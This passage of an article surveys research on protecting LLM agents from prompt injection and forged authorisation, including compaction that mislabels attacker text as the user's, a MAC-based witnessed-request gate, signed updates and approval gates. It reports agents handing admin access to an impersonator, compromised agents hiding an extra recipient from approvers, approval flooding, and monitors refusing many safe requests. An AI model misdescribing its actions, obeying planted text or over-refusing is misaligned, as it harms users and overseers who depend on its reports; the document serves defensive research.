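Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to write the summaries. Newer models usually flag injected instructions, so Fei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on a harder case. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and later asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and contains a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of 320 cases when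 GPT-4o wrote it and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. When the same two models wrote the policy from the user's own messages, it never allowed that payment.

The user had already given the right account, so an authorizer had enough information to refuse in this case. Compaction put both account numbers into one summary and labelled all of it as the user's. With policies based on these summaries, GPT-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

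The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary had turned the assistant's plan into the user's authorisation.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

Fei and colleagues describe this error in terms of access-control logic, which Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin set out in 1993. The logic deals with principals, which can be people, programs or cryptographic keys. "A says s" means that principal A has made the statement s. "A speaks for B" means that A's statements count as B's:

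if A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s

A signing key, for example, speaks for its owner, so a message signed with the key counts as the owner's message.

After compaction, the authorizer has

compactor says (user says "pay account X")

but it grants permissions as if it had

user says "pay account X"

The second statement follows from the first only if the compactor speaks for the user. The harness treats the compactor as if it does by labelling the summary as a user message, although the user never agreed to this.

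The false notice in the office example leads to the same error with different principals. The document's author says that the operator says the ban is over. An assistant that then emails the lawyer has treated the author as speaking for the operator. The logic can't detect a forgery, but it shows that the system has to link the text to the principal in a way the attacker can't fake.

### The witnessed-request gate

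Fei and colleagues propose a gate that gives the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy-writing model reads only the user's own messages, word for word. The gate works in three stages:

1. **When a message arrives.** Trusted code gives each user message the next number in the session. It then computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the session, the number, the source and the exact text. This code is the message's witness. The deployer can also have the code witness the output of selected tools, but documents, summaries and other text never get a witness.
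2. **At compaction.** Trusted code copies every witnessed message unchanged and computes a second MAC over the whole list in order. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
3. **Before a new policy.** The gate checks each witness and the list's MAC. It also compares the number of messages in the list with the number of witnesses issued so far. If everything matches, it passes the messages to the policy-writing model. If anything fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

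For a session with m witnessed messages, the two codes are

witness of message i = MAC(session, i, source, text)

commitment = MAC′(session, compaction number, m, full list)

where MAC and MAC′ use different secret keys.

Each check stops an attack that the others would miss. The witnesses let the gate reject forged user messages, and the commitment to the order lets it reject genuine messages that an attacker has swapped or repeated. The count prevents an attacker from withholding the latest message. For example, if a user writes "Send the draft to Ann" and then "Cancel that", an attacker without this check to stop them could present only the first message, which is genuine but grants a permission that the user has withdrawn. The compaction number prevents an attacker from reusing an old list.

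Fei and colleagues prove that the policy-writing model receives either the user's complete messages in the right order or nothing. The proof assumes that the keys and counters are secure and that only genuine messages receive witnesses. An attacker who can damage the stored messages can therefore stop the agent from working, but can't choose what it is allowed to do.

### How the gate performed

The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The table shows the results after compaction, with an uncompacted run in the last row for comparison.

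| What the policy-writing model reads | What the agent reads | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
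| Original request, no compaction | Full history | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded with the gate also succeeded in the uncompacted run, so compaction did not cause it. In the few cases where a policy from the gate would have allowed the attacker's action, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

Much of the improvement came from a simpler change, presenting the summary as a tool result. This stopped all the attacks even without the gate, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. But without the gate, the policy-writing model saw only the latest message. In the rent example, that message asked to pay this month's rent, and the resulting policy allowed a payment to anyone. The gate also gave the model the earlier message with the landlord's account, and blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

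Fei and colleagues also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and omitting messages, and ran 76 trials of each. In every trial, the policy-writing model received either exactly the user's messages or nothing. Verification took less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of the idea in Codex, where a reviewing model called Guardian checks the agent's actions against what the user authorised. Changes in August and October 2026 preserve the user's messages across compaction and attribute the summary to the assistant. Fei and colleagues rewrote summaries to include a payment request falsely attributed to the user. Guardian approved 5 of 33 attacker payments before the October change and none after it.

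A simple filter based on labels like these gave the policy-writing model the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. The filter failed only when messages passed through a file the agent could write to, such as a saved session. In that case, it accepted old user messages an attacker had replayed. Fei and colleagues therefore conclude that a harness doesn't need MACs if it keeps the user's messages where the agent can't change them. They tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial harness.

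### A sketch of signed policy updates

The gate alone would not protect the office assistant, because the employee really did ask it to email the lawyer. The operator also needs a way to prove which changes to the rule are genuine. The following design is a hypothetical extension of the gate, and Fei and colleagues did not build or test it.

Suppose the operator decides to let the legal team send one draft to the outside lawyer this week. An administrator enters the exception in a console that the agent can't reach, and the console signs it with a private key. The harness has only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. A MAC would be less suitable because anyone who can check a MAC can also create one.

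| Part of the update | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with the operator's private key | A planted document that passes as an update |
| Agent | The legal team's assistant | Reuse of an update meant for another agent |
| Number | 42, if the last update was 41 | Replay of an old update |
| Scope | One file to one address | A small exception that opens all outside email |
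| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | An exception that outlasts its purpose |

Ordinary code checks all five parts before the update reaches the monitor. If they are correct, the monitor stores the new rule, and the harness rewrites the pinned text to match. Otherwise the old rule stays in force. The false notice has no valid signature, so it changes nothing in the monitor even if the model treats it as real. A real announcement in a shared document also has no effect until the administrator issues the signed update.

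An attacker might also try to block an update. Keeping the old rule is safe if the missing update would have granted a permission, but not if it would have withdrawn one. Numbering the updates exposes a missing one only after a later one arrives, so the monitor could check the operator's server for the latest number before a risky action. The operator could also make every permission expire unless someone renews it.

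Signatures help less with rules that only a model can apply. A signature can prove that the operator wrote "Handle customer data with care", and the harness can pin that sentence. But the model still has to follow it, and a planted document could lead the model to treat some customer as an exception.

### Signed prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, proposed a broader system in February 2026. Their authenticated prompts carry a signature, a policy and a link to the prompt that led to them. If a user asks an agent to analyse sales data, for example, the agent might derive a second prompt to search a quarterly report. The second prompt inherits the restrictions of the first:

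allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

The child's list of forbidden resources instead includes everything that the parent, the tool or the organisation forbids. A derived prompt can add restrictions but cannot remove any, even if the model that wrote it acted on a false notice.

Under the same rule, a genuine message to the agent can't lift the ban on outside email. The operator would have to change the organisation's policy itself, so this system also needs a separate, secure way to do that.

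The signatures offer less protection than they seem to. The agent signs derived prompts with its own key, so a deceived agent can put a valid signature on a harmful prompt. The signature shows where the prompt came from, and the inherited policy limits the damage.

Rajagopalan and Rao also protect the agent's memory with a hash chain. After each step, software computes a new code from the previous code, the signed tool request and its result, so later tampering can be detected. But when the agent fetches a document containing a false notice, the notice enters the chain as a genuine tool result. The chain can prove that nobody has changed the notice since then, but not that the operator wrote it.

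They report that the system detected every attack in a representative set and raised no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Warnings that get lost

A system could instead attach a written warning to any claim that nobody has verified. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested this with models acting as safety monitors, which approve or refuse proposed actions. In each of 40 risky cases, a note claimed that someone had authorised the action. Hu compared notes that marked this claim as unverified with notes that did not.

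Removing the mark raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B. These increases overstate how persuasive the bare claim was, because the mark had made both models more cautious than usual. With no claim of authorisation, they approved 24% and 75% of the actions, respectively. Several other models approved most of the actions even with the mark.

Hu then passed marked notes through a summariser and a memory compressor, with no attacker involved. Approval of the risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor. A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval was still 43–48%. The summaries often gave the authorisation as the main point and moved the warning to the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorisation.

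With the warning intact, the three monitors in this test also refused 47–100% of safe requests. An instruction to reject unverified claims removed the effect for two Qwen models, but it made Llama refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim in a separate field that the monitor reads directly, but has not built such a system. In the gate, the witness serves this purpose because a summariser cannot reword it or move it to a different claim.

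### Authentic instructions that nobody should follow

A valid signature proves which key signed a message, but not that the key's owner used it or was allowed to give the order. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on a chain of four agents in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. The last agent, the Executor, normally needs a signed token for the task and a separate policy check before it acts. In the attack, a compromised reviewing agent had the signing secret and approved everything.

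With only the token check, the unsafe actions went through just as they did with no defence, while the policy check alone blocked them all. The researchers ran each condition once, on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The token result was almost inevitable, since anyone who steals the secret can sign anything, but it still supports their conclusion that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They did not test how much the tokens help when the secret is safe, which is when a signature should be most useful.

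For the office assistant, the software should therefore check that the signature is valid and that its key is allowed to make the change. An administrator's key might let its holder exempt one lawyer from the ban but not end it. This would limit the harm a thief could do with the key.

The witnessed-request gate has a related weakness, because text the user pastes counts as the user's own. If an employee copies a paragraph from an attacker's email into the chat, the harness gives those words a valid witness, and in access-control terms the employee has said them. The attacker could then redirect a payment the employee is entitled to make, but shouldn't be able to lift the ban on outside email, because the employee doesn't speak for the operator.

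The gate also can't help when the user tells the agent to take a value from a document, as when a tenant asks it to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives. Guardian approved the attacker's payment in 2 of 33 such cases, both before and after OpenAI's October change. To close this gap, the landlord or the service that delivers the notice would have to authenticate it. But a trusted email service can vouch only for the fields it produces itself, such as the delivery time, and not for what a stranger wrote in the message.

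### Asking a person

A system can also ask a person to confirm each risky action. The request has to reach the person by a route that the agent can't control, because an agent that believes a forged message may ask the forger to confirm it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes cases from a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues. In one, a stranger changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent accepted the stranger as the owner, deleted its own memory and handed over administrative access. In another, two agents distrusted an email but then asked the possibly compromised Discord account to confirm its own identity.

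Kodathala and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful approval. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and it must apply to exactly the action that runs. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, under which the customer must see the amount and the payee, and a change to either cancels the authorisation.

Many products fail the second condition because the agent writes the description that the person approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that a compromised coding agent can show a harmless description while it runs something else. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that keeps the agent out of this step:

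1. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway converts the call to a standard form, stores it and computes a hash of it.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation by the agent appears in a box labelled as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a code that depends on the hash and on a random number for this approval.
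4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

In one test, the user asked for a report to be sent to their boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to another address and left that copy out of its description of the action. Fifteen language models acted as the approver. All of them approved the action when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both addresses.

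With the card, the models caught 98% of the attacks in this experiment, up from 30% without it. They also refused 16% of the harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a busy employee would notice an extra address.

The researchers also examined ten software packages for building agents. They were able to test whether an action could change after approval in eight of them, and in four it could. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved session when it resumes, so anyone who can edit that session can replace the action.

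Even an unchanged command can do something that the person who approved it didn't expect. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer who approves an exact command to save changes to a code project. A script in the project runs before each save and adds every changed file, including one the developer meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code, without an attacker. Wang designed the project to expose the problem, so the figure doesn't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

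Wang then tied each approval to a keyed token that covered the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In the cases tested, the token stopped a different agent or session from using the approval. It didn't reliably stop the extra file from being saved, because the command matched the approved one in every one of those fields.

The effect of an action can also change after someone approves it, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. For example, an employee might approve an email to a mailing list, and someone might add an outsider to the list before the email goes out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an approval that works only once and lapses if the relevant facts change. If a person approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the agent needs a new approval to pay the invoice.

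People may also approve requests just to make them stop. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven packages for a limit on the number of requests in one run, and none had one. In five of them, a single model reply produced 20 requests. The researchers' own gateway has limits, but flooding still succeeded in 45–60% of trials with a simulated human approver. Some products make fewer requests by asking only when an action would leave a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code among them.

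The request must also go to someone with the authority to approve it. In the office example, a perfect approval card would show the employee the lawyer's address and the attached draft, and the employee would approve the email because it is what they asked for. To make an exception to the operator's ban, the system would have to send the card to an administrator.
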